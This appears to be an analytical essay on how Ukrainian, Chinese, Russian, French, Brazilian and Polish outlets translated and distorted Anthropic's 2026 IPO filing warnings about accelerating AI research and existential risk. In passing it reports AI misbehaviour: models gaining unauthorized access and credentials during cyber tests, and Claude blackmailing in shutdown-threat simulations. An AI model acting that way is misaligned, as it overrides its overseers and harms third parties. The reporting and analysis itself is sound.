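Сизов published his Ukrainian version on 4 November under the headline "Anthropic has come very close to creating self-built AI". The Chinese version on 凤凰网, written by the technology site IT Home, had appeared the previous afternoon as "Anthropic warns: recursive self-improvement of AI is close at hand". Both articles make the same points in the same order. They say that investors are looking at the finances but the fine print contains a surprise, and that some people fear recursive self-improvement while others hope for it. They then quote the filing, report the sceptics' objection that a share-sale document is also marketing, and suggest that readers should perhaps take Anthropic at its word. Neither article names TechCrunch, though the Ukrainian page uses a TechCrunch illustration.

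Some of the phrases also appear elsewhere. Сизов writes that Anthropic released "another small sensation" in the fine print, and the Chinese financial news agency Cailianshe writes that it threw "a small bomb". Cailianshe wrote the text of 东方财富网's *AI自我演进恐成现实* (2026), the report that was online by 11:23 in Beijing. *Anthropic met en garde que son IA Claude est dangereusement proche*, an article on the French programmers' site Developpez.com, says Anthropic dropped "une véritable bombe", a real bombshell, in its financial documents. It also describes an AI able to "build itself", much like the Ukrainian headline. These similarities suggest a common source, though shared phrases are weaker evidence than a whole article that follows the same order.

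Cailianshe's headline reads, roughly, "Could AI self-evolution become reality? Anthropic's prospectus hides a mine: it is already close to an RSI model!" The agency rewrote more than IT Home did. It added its own definition of RSI, in which AI systems design and develop their later versions without human intervention, and said nobody had achieved this yet. The definition is good, and close to what Anthropic had written in June. But Anthropic's forecast of 2 November was about the AI research threshold, not RSI in this sense, so the better definition makes the headline more misleading.

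TechCrunch and its translators had some basis for writing about RSI. In a passage that both Сизов and IT Home translate, Anthropic told investors that its safety policy sets out how it will monitor and reduce risks as it approaches what people have called "recursive self-improvement". The journalists added "very close" and the idea that a particular model was about to have this ability.

Some reports also made it unclear who had said what. Сизов mentions that many people dismissed RSI as a buzzword when the term became popular earlier in the year, and he links to a TechCrunch article from May. The Chinese version introduces the same observation with "IT Home noticed". On the evening of 2 November, Hunt wrote in English that Anthropic had "told TechCrunch" its future models might soon reach the threshold. Anthropic had in fact told the SEC and its future shareholders, who could sue if the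 statement was false, so a reader who takes it for a remark to a reporter will give it too little weight.

The Chinese version on 凤凰网 was at least three steps removed from the filing. The portal added a notice that a user had uploaded the article and that the platform only provided storage.

### What changed in translation

Сизов and IT Home worked from the same article, so comparing them shows how much can depend on the translator. The table gives some of Anthropic's phrases with literal English versions of the two translations.

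| Anthropic's filing | Сизов (Ukrainian) | IT Home (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| "may imminently meet" | may soon reach | may soon reach |
| "dramatically accelerated progress" | considerably accelerated progress | explosive technological progress |
| "have not designated" any current model as exceeding the threshold | have not designated any | have determined that none has crossed this red line |
| "does not anticipate being able to safely use Claude" | do not expect to be able to use Claude safely | do not intend to safely let Claude |
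| "if and when" it becomes technically possible | if and when | even if |

The first row is surprising because the coverage mostly exaggerates, and here it understates. Both translators weakened "imminently" to "soon", as did the French and Russian reporters, who wrote "bientôt" and "вскоре". IT Home's headline uses "close at hand", but to describe RSI, not the threshold.

In the second row, one translation weakens "dramatically" to "considerably", and the other probably strengthens it to "explosive". The Chinese version also loses the idea of acceleration, because progress can be explosive without speeding up, as when a model improves ninefold every year for five years. Anthropic's test is whether the pace has doubled, and neither translation includes that number.

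"Red line" is a worse choice, because nobody is supposed to cross a red line. Under the RSP, Anthropic can cross the threshold without breaking its own rules, but a Chinese reader would reasonably assume that crossing it was a violation.

IT Home made another mistake in the same sentence. Anthropic had written that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, which left open whether any did. IT Home wrote in Chinese that Anthropic had considered its models and found that none exceeded it. The difference mattered because Anthropic was still assessing the data. IT Home did translate the words about the continuing assessment, so its readers read that Anthropic had reached a conclusion and then that the assessment was unfinished.

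Сизов translates the quotation correctly but then makes the same mistake, writing that none of the models has crossed the threshold. Both translators probably took the looser summary from TechCrunch, so the mistake may not have started in China.

The article's description of people who fear RSI also changed, from "opponents of AI" in Ukrainian to "pessimists about AI risk" in Chinese. The Chinese is fairer, since plenty of people, including some at Anthropic, worry about RSI without opposing AI. The Chinese version also turns a vague aside at the end into a policy proposal. The Ukrainian text suggests acting, and "perhaps governing", accordingly, while the Chinese suggests setting up regulatory rules.

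### Inability, intention and prohibition

The most serious change was to Anthropic's statement that it did not expect to be able to safely let Claude design successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. IT Home wrote that Anthropic did not intend to do this, and Xinzhiyuan, a Chinese outlet that specialises in AI, called the statement a prohibition.

Anthropic's sentence is a forecast about what will be safe. An intention is what the company plans to do, and a prohibition is a rule that someone has made and could enforce. The three are easy to confuse because they all seem to result in Claude not building its successors alone, but they lead to different results when circumstances change.

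Suppose a competitor pulls ahead in 2028 and Anthropic responds by letting Claude design the next model alone, although the company still thinks this is unsafe. This would not contradict the forecast in the filing, but it would reverse a stated intention or break a prohibition if Anthropic had made either.

Suppose that in 2028 researchers find a reliable way to check AI-designed models without human involvement. If Anthropic's statement was a forecast, it would turn out to be wrong, though honestly made, and the company could use the new method without going back on anything it had said. If the statement was an intention, the company would need a new plan. A prohibition would block even the safe method until somebody lifted it.

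The three claims also call for different follow-up questions. A reporter who reads a forecast should ask why Anthropic thinks the practice would be unsafe and how sure it is. A reporter who reads about a prohibition should ask who made the rule, where it is written down and what happens to someone who breaks it. Those questions had no answers on 2 November, because Anthropic was only considering changes to the RSP.

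The word "safely" in IT Home's sentence suggests an error. In English, it belongs with "being able to", because the difficulty lies in doing it safely. IT Home replaced the ability with an intention but kept the adverb, so in its version Anthropic does not intend to *safely* let Claude design models by itself. Taken literally, this leaves open whether the company might do it unsafely. IT Home also changed "if and when" to "even if". Together, the two changes turn a cautious prediction ("we don't expect to be able to, if and when it becomes possible") into what sounds like a vow ("we don't intend to, even if it becomes possible").

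The sentence just before the quotation may explain the slip. In both the Ukrainian and the Chinese versions, Anthropic "promises" to keep people involved in its research for the time being. That word probably also came from TechCrunch. A translator who had just written "promises" could easily have read the quotation as the promise itself. Сизов translated the quotation literally, so his text has a promise followed by a forecast.

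Readers of either Chinese outlet would have thought Anthropic had bound itself more tightly than it had. But Xinzhiyuan's headline made the company look more reckless than the filing did, because it announced that the red line had already been crossed. Anthropic did determine on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on "what we expect from future models", according to the second amendment as quoted by Zinner. The word "crossed" therefore became partly right, though it was still wrong to call the threshold a red line.

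### Russia

The technology site 3DNews covered the filing on 3 November and said Anthropic was on the threshold of a self-improving model. Sizov's second paragraph makes almost the same claim, describing Anthropic as "on the threshold" of creating a model capable of recursive self-improvement (RSI). This makes TechCrunch a plausible source for 3DNews, but the phrase is so common that the match is weak evidence.

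The word "threshold" can mislead readers here. In Ukrainian and Russian, as in English, being on the threshold of something means being about to do it, but the threshold in the RSP is a level on a measure of research speed. Someone who reads that Anthropic is near a threshold related to RSI can easily conclude that the company is about to reach RSI. Сизов uses the word in both senses within one article.

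Life.ru's *ИИ начал помогать создавать собственных преемников* (2026) appeared four days later. The full headline translates as "AI has begun helping to create its own successors: Anthropic warned of a dangerous threshold". Life.ru, a Russian news site, operates with financial support from the country's Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media, according to a notice on its pages.

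"Helping" is accurate because it implies that researchers are still involved, but it isn't news, since Claude had been helping for a long time. "Dangerous" is Life.ru's own word for a threshold that METR describes as an early warning.

Life.ru's article keeps most of what matters in the November warning, and is more accurate than TechCrunch's translators on two of the points they blurred. It makes clear that the forecast concerns future models. It says no current Claude model has "officially" reached the threshold, which correctly suggests that the company has yet to make a formal decision. It also reports that Anthropic had failed to detect an acceleration of its own research in time, whereas TechCrunch's summary referred instead to leaps in the abilities of particular models.

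Life.ru also tried to explain the threshold. It told readers that one of the criteria is that AI makes it possible to achieve in one year progress that would have taken two years without it. Сизов and IT Home give no figure, so Life.ru's explanation is an improvement, but it is slightly wrong because it leaves out one of the policy's two baselines. AI that merely offset a slowdown could satisfy Life.ru's criterion, and Anthropic had rewritten its definition in July to exclude that case.

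Life.ru understates the warning in two places. It describes future models as soon "approaching" the threshold, whereas Anthropic wrote that it might soon meet the threshold. Its opening sentence also describes the threshold as a point after which AI will be able to speed up the creation of its successors considerably, but the threshold is the speed-up itself, whether observed or expected.

The article then covers material that was not in the November additions. It reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added in September, a figure Anthropic had already published in October. It lists leaks of confidential data, unforeseen actions by autonomous systems, research on chemical and biological weapons, and scenarios that could threaten humanity. It also warns that mistakes a model makes while building the next one could pass to later generations. Readers get a fuller idea of Anthropic's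 worries but can't tell which were new.

The definition of the threshold and the code figure are the best evidence that Life.ru did more than translate TechCrunch. Neither appears in Сизов's version of TechCrunch's article, so Life.ru must have found them somewhere else, perhaps in Anthropic's own documents. Life.ru's link to the filing is weaker evidence, because Сизов also links to it and probably copied the link along with the text.

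The state funding has no obvious effect on how the article describes the warning, but this is only one article. Two websites can't represent the whole Russian press, which also includes RBC, Kommersant, Forbes Russia and the state news agency TASS.

### France

French outlets published both careful and alarming accounts. On the morning of 3 November, Imperatrice (2026), in *Anthropic pense approcher d'un tournant majeur dans l'IA*, reported on the technology site Numerama that Anthropic believed it was nearing a major turning point in AI "but might not see it coming". Hers is the only foreign headline on the warning that mentions the problem of late detection, the firmest part of the warning.

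She also correctly writes that Anthropic's *future* models could soon speed up the development of their successors considerably, and that the company was late to detect the acceleration of its research. She refers to "certain accelerations", though Anthropic's sentence does not establish that there was more than one. She reports that Anthropic plans to strengthen the monitoring of its internal systems. In the filing, the company was only considering changes to its policy, but she may mean the logging that the RSP already provides for once Anthropic meets the threshold.

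About an hour later, Guyot (2026) covered the warning for Clubic, another technology site, in *Avant son entrée en Bourse, le créateur de Claude*. The headline refers to a "troubling" warning from Claude's creator ahead of its stock-market debut but doesn't describe the warning. The summary is much better. It says that AI could speed up its own evolution by helping researchers develop new models, and that this loop might advance faster than the methods for controlling it. This matches the filing's sentence about capabilities outrunning safety measures, and the summary describes people as still doing the research.

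In Developpez.com's headline, Anthropic warns that "its AI Claude is dangerously close" to RSI, described as a faster but uncontrollable path to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). The headline replaces future models with Claude, a product people already use, and replaces the threshold with RSI itself. The word "uncontrollable" also presents a forecast about safety as a known property of the technology. The forecast covered only unsupervised use and left open whether people could control the process if they stayed involved.

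Developpez.com similarly overstated the certainty of a later story. In the headline of *L'automatisation du développement de l'IA par Anthropic inquiète les chercheurs*, it reported as fact that Anthropic had passed its own alert threshold in July, though METR had only called this plausible.

Two earlier French-language reports offer a baseline. One is *Drôle de pub ! Anthropic alerte contre les "risques existentiels pour l'humanité"* (Rahmoune, 2026), which Clubic published on 29 September, nearly four weeks before the S-1 became public. It covers the draft prospectus, which Reuters had reported on that month. "Drôle de pub" means roughly "funny sort of advert", and its summary includes the joke that Anthropic was devoting much of its marketing to the idea that its technology could end the world.

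In its social media text for that article, Clubic added that a third of the document dealt with existential risks. This is almost certainly a misunderstanding. About a third of the public version covered risks of every kind, and only a small part of that third concerned human extinction.

The other report is Euronews' *IPO d'Anthropic* (2026), published the day the S-1 became public. Its headline mentions both soaring revenue and a warning about AI's risks to "humanity". The page's code contains an English working title, "Anthropic's IPO filing shows off soaring revenues", so the French article probably began as an English one. A report in a country's own language may therefore reveal little about how journalists there saw the story.

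The November reports all come from technology sites, whose readers and habits differ from those of Le Monde, Les Echos or the broadcaster BFM. A general newspaper would have had to explain what Claude was before explaining a threshold in a safety policy, and might have left out the threshold.

### Brazil and Poland

On 3 November Antonelli (2026) covered the warning for the Brazilian technology site Olhar Digital in *Anthropic diz que IA pode acelerar o próprio desenvolvimento*. The headline is ambiguous because "pode" means both "can" and "may", and an English translation would have to choose between them. It could mean that AI is able to speed up its own development or that it might do so. Both are true, since Claude was already speeding up some of Anthropic's work, but only the second matches the forecast in the filing. The French reporters avoided the ambiguity with "pourrait", which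 clearly means "could" or "might".

Antonelli writes in the summary that Anthropic may be close to "autossuperação recursiva". The usual Portuguese for self-improvement would be "autoaperfeiçoamento". "Autossuperação" means surpassing oneself, and people normally use it for an athlete or someone who has overcome a hardship. It makes gradual improvement, such as an AI system making each new version 1% better, sound like a breakthrough.

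The picture caption refers in the present tense to "RSI technology" that allows AI systems to improve their own development, as though it were an existing product. The headline and standfirst are more careful. The standfirst reports that Anthropic is *considering* an update to its safety policies, which matches the filing and is more accurate than the "promise" in the Ukrainian and Chinese versions.

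In *Anthropic alarmuje. Sztuczna inteligencja może wymknąć się spod kontroli*, published on the Polish technology site Instalki.pl, Banasiak (2026) wrote that Anthropic was sounding the alarm and that AI "may slip out of control". He kept closer to the filing in his summary, writing that new models might develop faster than people will be able to control them.

The headline's wording resembles a passage in TechCrunch's article which, in Сизов's translation, describes a scenario feared by opponents of AI, in which it slips out of human control. If Banasiak took the phrase from TechCrunch, he attributed the opponents' fear to Anthropic. But "slip out of control" is a stock phrase in Polish too, and the headline could be his own summary of Anthropic's warning that it might lose visibility into some of its processes.

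### Singapore

A search found no report on the November warning from The Straits Times, CNA, The Business Times or any other Singaporean outlet. Singaporean coverage of Anthropic's prospectus dates from September and October, before the amendment, so it can't show how journalists there reported the admission about the missed acceleration or the forecast about the threshold.

That doesn't mean Singapore's newsrooms ignored the story. Fortune's report on the new accounts appeared at 11:58 p.m. Singapore time on 2 November, so editors there would have started the next day with a choice of financial reports that mostly left the warning out or put it near the end. If they ran one of those, even a competent article could easily have omitted the warning.

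### Do the differences follow countries or sources?

The table compares what the headlines and summaries present as close or possible. The last column gives the likely source where there is evidence for one.

| Report | Country | What is close or possible | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DNews | Russia | A self-improving model | Unclear |
| Life.ru | Russia | A threshold for faster AI research | Filing and other material |
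| Imperatrice | France | Faster development of future models | Unclear |
| Guyot | France | AI speeding up its evolution by helping researchers | Unclear |
| Developpez.com | France | Claude capable of RSI | Probably TechCrunch |
| Сизов | Ukraine | Self-built AI | TechCrunch |
| IT Home | China | RSI | TechCrunch |
| Cailianshe | China | An RSI model | TechCrunch, partly rewritten |
| Antonelli | Brazil | Recursive "self-surpassing" | Unclear |
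| Banasiak | Poland | Loss of control | Unclear |

Some reports are closer to foreign coverage than to other reports from their own country, which suggests that country was not the main influence. Of the three French reports, Developpez.com's is closer to the Ukrainian and Chinese reports than to Numerama's or Clubic's. Life.ru's report has more in common with Imperatrice's than with that of 3DNews, the other Russian outlet.

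The source explains more. The three reports with the clearest links to TechCrunch, in two languages and two countries, all present RSI as close, and Hunt's English rewrite does too, with an "RSI threshold". The evidence for these links is the order of the paragraphs, the shared phrases and, in Hunt's case, an explicit credit. It doesn't include the claim about RSI, so the argument isn't circular. The evidence is weaker for Developpez.com.

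The source explains only some of the differences in coverage. Сизов and IT Home translated the same article, but one kept a forecast that the other turned into an intention. The subject also affected the tone. Clubic joked about the end of the world in September but described a research loop quite soberly in November, when Anthropic had given it something more specific to report. Headlines also distort the story. Guyot's and Banasiak's are both vaguer or more alarming than the summaries beneath them.

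Ten articles, nearly all from technology and finance sites, are far too few to show what people in Russia, France or any other country think about AI. A better test would compare what general newspapers in several countries cut from or added to the same agency report. It would also need to distinguish translation errors from editorial choices. IT Home's "do not intend", for example, looks like a translation error and shouldn't be taken as evidence of a Chinese view of Anthropic.

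The claim that Anthropic was "very close" to RSI appeared in English, Ukrainian and Chinese within two days, but in all three languages it came from one article about a few sentences in the filing. Readers who checked the claim might have mistaken the repetition for independent confirmation.

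## The online claim that the company "admits its product could end humanity"

A much shorter account of the filing also circulated online, saying that Anthropic "admits its product could end humanity". Searches found no article or post with exactly those words, so the phrase probably condenses several similar ones. The closest is in TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026), a 29 September report on a draft of the filing. Its writer found it surprising that "a company warns its products could bring about the end of humanity". On the same day, the editor of WPS News, a small outlet in the Philippines, described Anthropic as "formally admitting that its products might cause irreversible harm" in *Anthropic Tells Investors Its AI Could Threaten Humanity* (2026).

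Justin Brown criticises the shortened claim in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*, published by Direct Message News on 20 November 2026. He attributes the line "they admit it could end the world" to people who want AI development stopped, and objects that it leaves out the conditions in Anthropic's sentence.

None of these versions is about the speed of AI research. TechSpot and WPS News wrote about a different passage, five weeks before Anthropic added the November warning.

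### Older than the filing

Most of the phrase was circulating before journalists had seen any of the prospectus. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and posted about AI's dangers on X. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post, which said that AI developers sincerely think their work "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was right.

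Coxon had written about AI in general, but Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* changed the subject of Coxon's sentence to "the product". It also reported that Coxon's post had 86 million views by the next morning. *The AI apocalypse warnings are getting louder*, a newsletter article from The Peak, said employees were warning that "their products may end civilization". The word "admits" came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who wrote that the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity".

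Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published on 10 September, parodied the filing with a list of invented risk factors. In the first, the company can't promise that what it sells won't "precipitate the collapse of civilization".

The actual wording was first reported on 28 September in Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Reuters had seen the draft prospectus and reported that Anthropic planned to caution investors that "advanced AI" could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A few paragraphs later, Reuters wrote that few companies, if any, had suggested "their technology could cause potential human extinction". This first report, which TechSpot worked from, therefore contained both the general wording and a narrower paraphrase.

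Android Authority, a site about phones, followed on 30 September with *Claude maker warns that advanced AI could be a 'catastrophic' threat* (Keverenge, 2026), which kept the phrase "advanced AI". A second round of reports began when Anthropic published the S-1 on 26 October. They included Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026), CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and AsiaOne's *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026), which attributed the warning to the chief executive rather than the filing.

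| Report | Date | What is dangerous | What it might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 28 September | "advanced AI" | pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| TechSpot | 29 September | "its AI" | "end humanity" |
| Keverenge | 30 September | "advanced AI" | be a "catastrophic" threat |
| Mills (Axios) | 26 October | "its own technology" | "put humanity at risk" |
| Nolan (Fortune) | 26 October | "the technology the company sells" | bring "the end of humanity" |
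| ABC News | 27 October | "its products" | pose "existential risk to humanity" |
| CBS News | 27 October | "Anthropic's frontier models" | pose "extraordinary risks" |
| AsiaOne | 27 October | "advanced AI" | "pose an existential threat to humanity" |

Careful and careless versions of the wording both appeared within a day of the first report, and large American newsrooms used "its own technology" or "its products" a month later, so the wording did not become steadily less careful. Whoever shortened the sentence for social media could have copied similar wording from reputable news outlets.

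### How the warning about harm met the warning about pace

None of the statements that reporters attributed to the 2 November amendment mentions extinction. But the two warnings were easy to combine, partly because both were almost certainly in that document. Anthropic's sentence about existential risk appears in the October filing and in the prospectus that Brown quoted after the shares had begun trading, and an amendment usually reprints the whole filing.

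The October filing also included worries about pace. Mills put the threat to humanity near the top of her article and, further down, quoted the warning about capabilities outrunning safety measures.

Some of the people who fear extinction connect it with recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), Hubinger said the risk from current models was low and that his concern was future systems capable of RSI. Most headlines left that out. On 19 November, the day the shares began trading, the safety campaigner Max Tegmark wrote that Anthropic's leaders warn in public of RSI "creating uncontrollable systems that could cause human extinction within a decade". His post, which Direct Message News reproduces, is the clearest documented case of the two warnings being combined. Tegmark was describing what the leaders say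 generally, not the amendment, but a reader who remembered the RSI headlines from early November could have thought the extinction warning was part of the same disclosure.

The connection is reasonable as an argument. If safety work on each model takes five months and a new model is ready every six, the safety team has a month to spare. If a new model is ready every three months and the safety work still takes five, the team falls further behind with each one.

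Either warning could come true without the other. Someone could use an existing model to help make a biological weapon while AI research continued at its usual speed. Research could also double in speed without a disaster, if safety work kept up. Merging the two warnings makes an old statement about what might go wrong look like the news of 2 November, and draws attention from the actual news that Anthropic had failed to notice an acceleration.

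### The sentence in the filing

ABC News printed the original in full. Anthropic wrote that people "within our organization", as well as outside researchers, regulators, policymakers and others in the industry, had raised concerns that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not build and run them with appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. The danger would be greatest if people misused, copied or weaponized such systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

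"Admits" is the least justified word in the short version, because it suggests that Anthropic had been hiding something. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. In the filing, Anthropic was more guarded than Amodei. It said only that people had raised concerns, not whether its management shared them.

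The word "admits" has some justification, though. Anthropic did concede that some of its own people were worried. Lawyers also use "admission" broadly, for almost any statement by one side that the other side offers as evidence against it. Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

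Other passages are admissions in the ordinary sense. They report facts about the past, and they got less attention than the risk of extinction. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also wrote that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got round them.

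Reuters was closer to the original than ABC News or TechSpot on whether the warning was about Anthropic's own product. The phrase "sufficiently advanced AI systems" neither singles out Claude nor excludes it. It would be unreasonable to read the sentence as a warning only about other companies' AI, because Anthropic listed it among the risks to its own business and warned elsewhere in the filing that developing highly advanced models could raise "the risk that our models cause harm".

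The word "product" is misleading because it suggests the Claude people can buy today. The filing's evidence about existing models mostly concerns misuse and bad behaviour in tests, including "behavior resembling blackmail". TechSpot describes the best-known example, in which researchers gave Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that another system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In a later simulation that combined a shutdown threat with conflicting goals, the model resorted to blackmail 96% of the time. The researchers had designed the scenarios to force a choice between harmful behaviour and accepting replacement or failure, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic later reported that its newer models had stopped resorting to blackmail in those tests.

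That is a real problem with an existing product, but it is far from the end of humanity. WPS News makes the same distinction. Researchers can measure deception and resistance to shutdown in a laboratory, but nobody has shown that an AI system has the access and resources it would need to destroy civilization.

The shortened claim keeps the word "could" but drops the "if" that followed it. "Could" fits a chance of one in a million as well as it fits Hubinger's personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade, and the prospectus gives no probability or date. State of AI calls an estimate like Hubinger's "a considered guess", which is fair, since there are no past cases of extinction by AI from which to calculate one.

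The missing condition about appropriate safeguards is less reassuring than it looks, because safeguards that failed to prevent a catastrophe would hardly count as appropriate. It comes close to meaning that AI will be safe as long as the safety measures work. Anthropic says its current measures are incomplete, and Hubinger wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

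"End humanity" describes only the worst outcome in a wider category. An engineered epidemic that killed millions would be catastrophic without ending humanity. Philosophers usually define existential risks to include extinction and disasters that people survive but never recover from, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Anthropic wrote elsewhere in the filing that AI could concentrate power and wealth, so it was not thinking only of extinction.

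### What the short version gets right

The short version describes the filing poorly, but it arguably conveys what senior people at Anthropic believe better than the filing does. Someone who read only the lawyers' sentence would learn that various people had raised concerns about certain systems under certain conditions, but not that the chief executive puts the chance of disaster at 10% or more, or that Hubinger had written "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers "believe their technology could cause human extinction". Coxon said that many executives tone down what they tell the press and express fear in private. If he is right, the company's careful wording understates what its leaders think, and a blunt summary partly corrects for that.

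The claim also conveys how odd it was for a company to ask the public to finance the technology that its own staff feared. A more careful summary can easily obscure this.

The online claim gives readers nothing they can check, and it gives people who don't believe AI could end humanity a reason to ignore the whole document. The blogger Reece (2026) responded to the Reuters report with "Yawn". He put the risk to humanity at 0% and said he was tired of extreme rhetoric, though he still wanted developers to be careful. Even if he is right about extinction, the models still broke into outside systems, and Anthropic was late to notice that its research had sped up.

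### Why would a company write this?

People have offered four explanations for the warning: Anthropic might believe it, want legal protection, be promoting itself to investors, or be seeking regulation that suits it.

Coxon and Hubinger provide the main testimony that such warnings are sincere. Coxon, who had just resigned, wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." His testimony is credible because he also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, so he had little reason to protect Anthropic's reputation. But he vouched only for the beliefs of the people building AI. He resigned nearly three weeks before Reuters reported on the draft, and did not say why the company's lawyers chose particular words.

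Tegmark replies that Anthropic warns in public while racing in private, and tells prospective investors that recursive self-improvement is its "competitive advantage". That is a serious criticism of the company's conduct but weak evidence that its fear is fake. Anthropic says that if a careful developer stops, the least careful ones will set the pace. A company can believe that, be frightened and still race, whether or not it should.

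Brown gives the simplest version of the legal explanation, that securities law requires the warning. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks. His point explains the length of the list better than it explains the inclusion of this risk. CBS News also quoted an expert as saying, "This is not an ordinary technology risk." Both remarks can be true, because a routine list can include an extraordinary risk.

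A comparison with SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, suggests that the law can't be the whole explanation. By TechSpot's count, risk factors took up about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of SpaceX's prospectus (14%) and about 80 of 261 in Anthropic's draft (31%). Both companies faced the same disclosure rules, but they may have had different facts to disclose, and Anthropic had employees warning of extinction under their own names.

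State of AI anticipated this on 9 September. It argued that if Anthropic played the danger down in its prospectus, the company's head of alignment science would be on record contradicting it. If Anthropic described the danger as its staff did, plaintiffs and hostile politicians could quote the prospectus. The site expected lawyers to present the danger as regulatory, reputational and legal risks to the business. That was about half right, because Anthropic named existential risk outright, but Chakravorti found that the prospectus presents the harms as possible costs to Anthropic.

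His comparison is some of the best support for the legal explanation. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, drawn partly from investigations and court cases. One recurring pattern is deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they rely on a machine. He found no mention of deskilling in the prospectus, and only one passing mention of overreliance. A company writing mainly to warn the public would probably have included more harms to other people. One could reply that a prospectus is for investors, and that Anthropic publishes its general warnings elsewhere.

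The most popular cynical explanation is that the warnings are promotion. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) said in June that critics "have long accused Anthropic of 'doom marketing'". Tangermann, in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He’s Creating Could Ravage Human*, argues that AI leaders frighten people to sell themselves as the remedy. Keverenge described Anthropic's warnings as "now part of its pitch to investors", and TechCrunch reported a similar suspicion about the November warning.

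The best-developed argument comes from Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence, in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). He argues that if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments will have to buy it to defend themselves, where before they had a choice. He said of the attention the warnings attracted, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow."

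This works for some dangers but not others. A bank that fears AI-assisted hackers may well buy an AI system to find its own weak points, but nobody will buy a Claude subscription to prevent human extinction. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, told the same reporters that investors don't generally ask whether a company will end civilization. If they don't care, the sentence does little to win them over. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said some of his peers thought the talk could backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake and dilute their shares.

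The layout of the filing is also evidence against reading the sentence as promotion. In the introduction, where Anthropic was plainly selling itself, it wrote about scientific progress, economic growth and cures for diseases. It discussed existential risk only in the risk factors and, in Mowshowitz's view, only briefly. Anthropic's public warnings over the years, which helped it stand out as the safety-conscious laboratory, are more plausibly promotional than this sentence.

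Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day. The warning did not deter enough investors to make the sale fail, but these figures don't show whether anyone bought shares because of the warning.

David Sacks, an investor close to President Trump, has long accused Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage. The charge is usually that strict rules would shut out competitors, which makes some economic sense. If every developer had to pay for a $50 million annual audit, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half.

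But a risk factor is an awkward way to ask for such a rule, and the responses did not obviously help Anthropic. Senator Elizabeth Warren told Amodei in a letter that the risks needed "greater scrutiny" before the stock market became tied to them. Sanders had already promised a bill to ban superintelligence. Sacks himself had said after Coxon's resignation that the share sale "must be paused" until someone investigated the researcher's claims. A company seeking light regulation that favored incumbents would have been gambling heavily a few weeks before selling its shares.

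### Evidence that could separate the explanations

These explanations overlap. WPS News wrote that the founders' plan to keep control of the company might be sincere and also insulate them from shareholders, and the warning could have mixed motives too. On present evidence, legal duty best explains why the sentence is in the filing, and sincere belief explains why the company had a concern to disclose. The case for promotion or regulatory strategy as the main motive is weaker.

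Earlier drafts could test this. A company that uses the SEC's confidential review normally has to publish its drafts too, so it should be possible to compare the June version with the later ones. If the existential-risk sentence was there on 1 June, the September resignation did not prompt it. If it first appeared after Coxon and Hubinger spoke out, the legal explanation becomes stronger, because their posts had made it riskier to say nothing. Letters from SEC staff asking for fuller disclosure would also support that explanation.

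The roadshow presentation would be the best evidence about promotion. It would support Singh's account if the slides presented the danger of AI as a reason to expect higher sales, and count against it if they focused on revenue and customers and mentioned the danger only in the small print.

Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* suggests that other AI companies' filings will include similar warnings. If developers with no reputation for worrying about extinction copy Anthropic's sentence almost word for word, it will start to look like standard legal language. That would not make Anthropic's original warning insincere, but it would make later ones much less informative.

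The best evidence of Anthropic's motives on regulation is which rules it lobbies for. In June it suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown in AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. A slowdown would cost Anthropic money, but it could also preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead, so the proposal is consistent with either sincere concern or self-interest. Support for rules that fell hardest on the largest developers would be stronger evidence of sincere concern.

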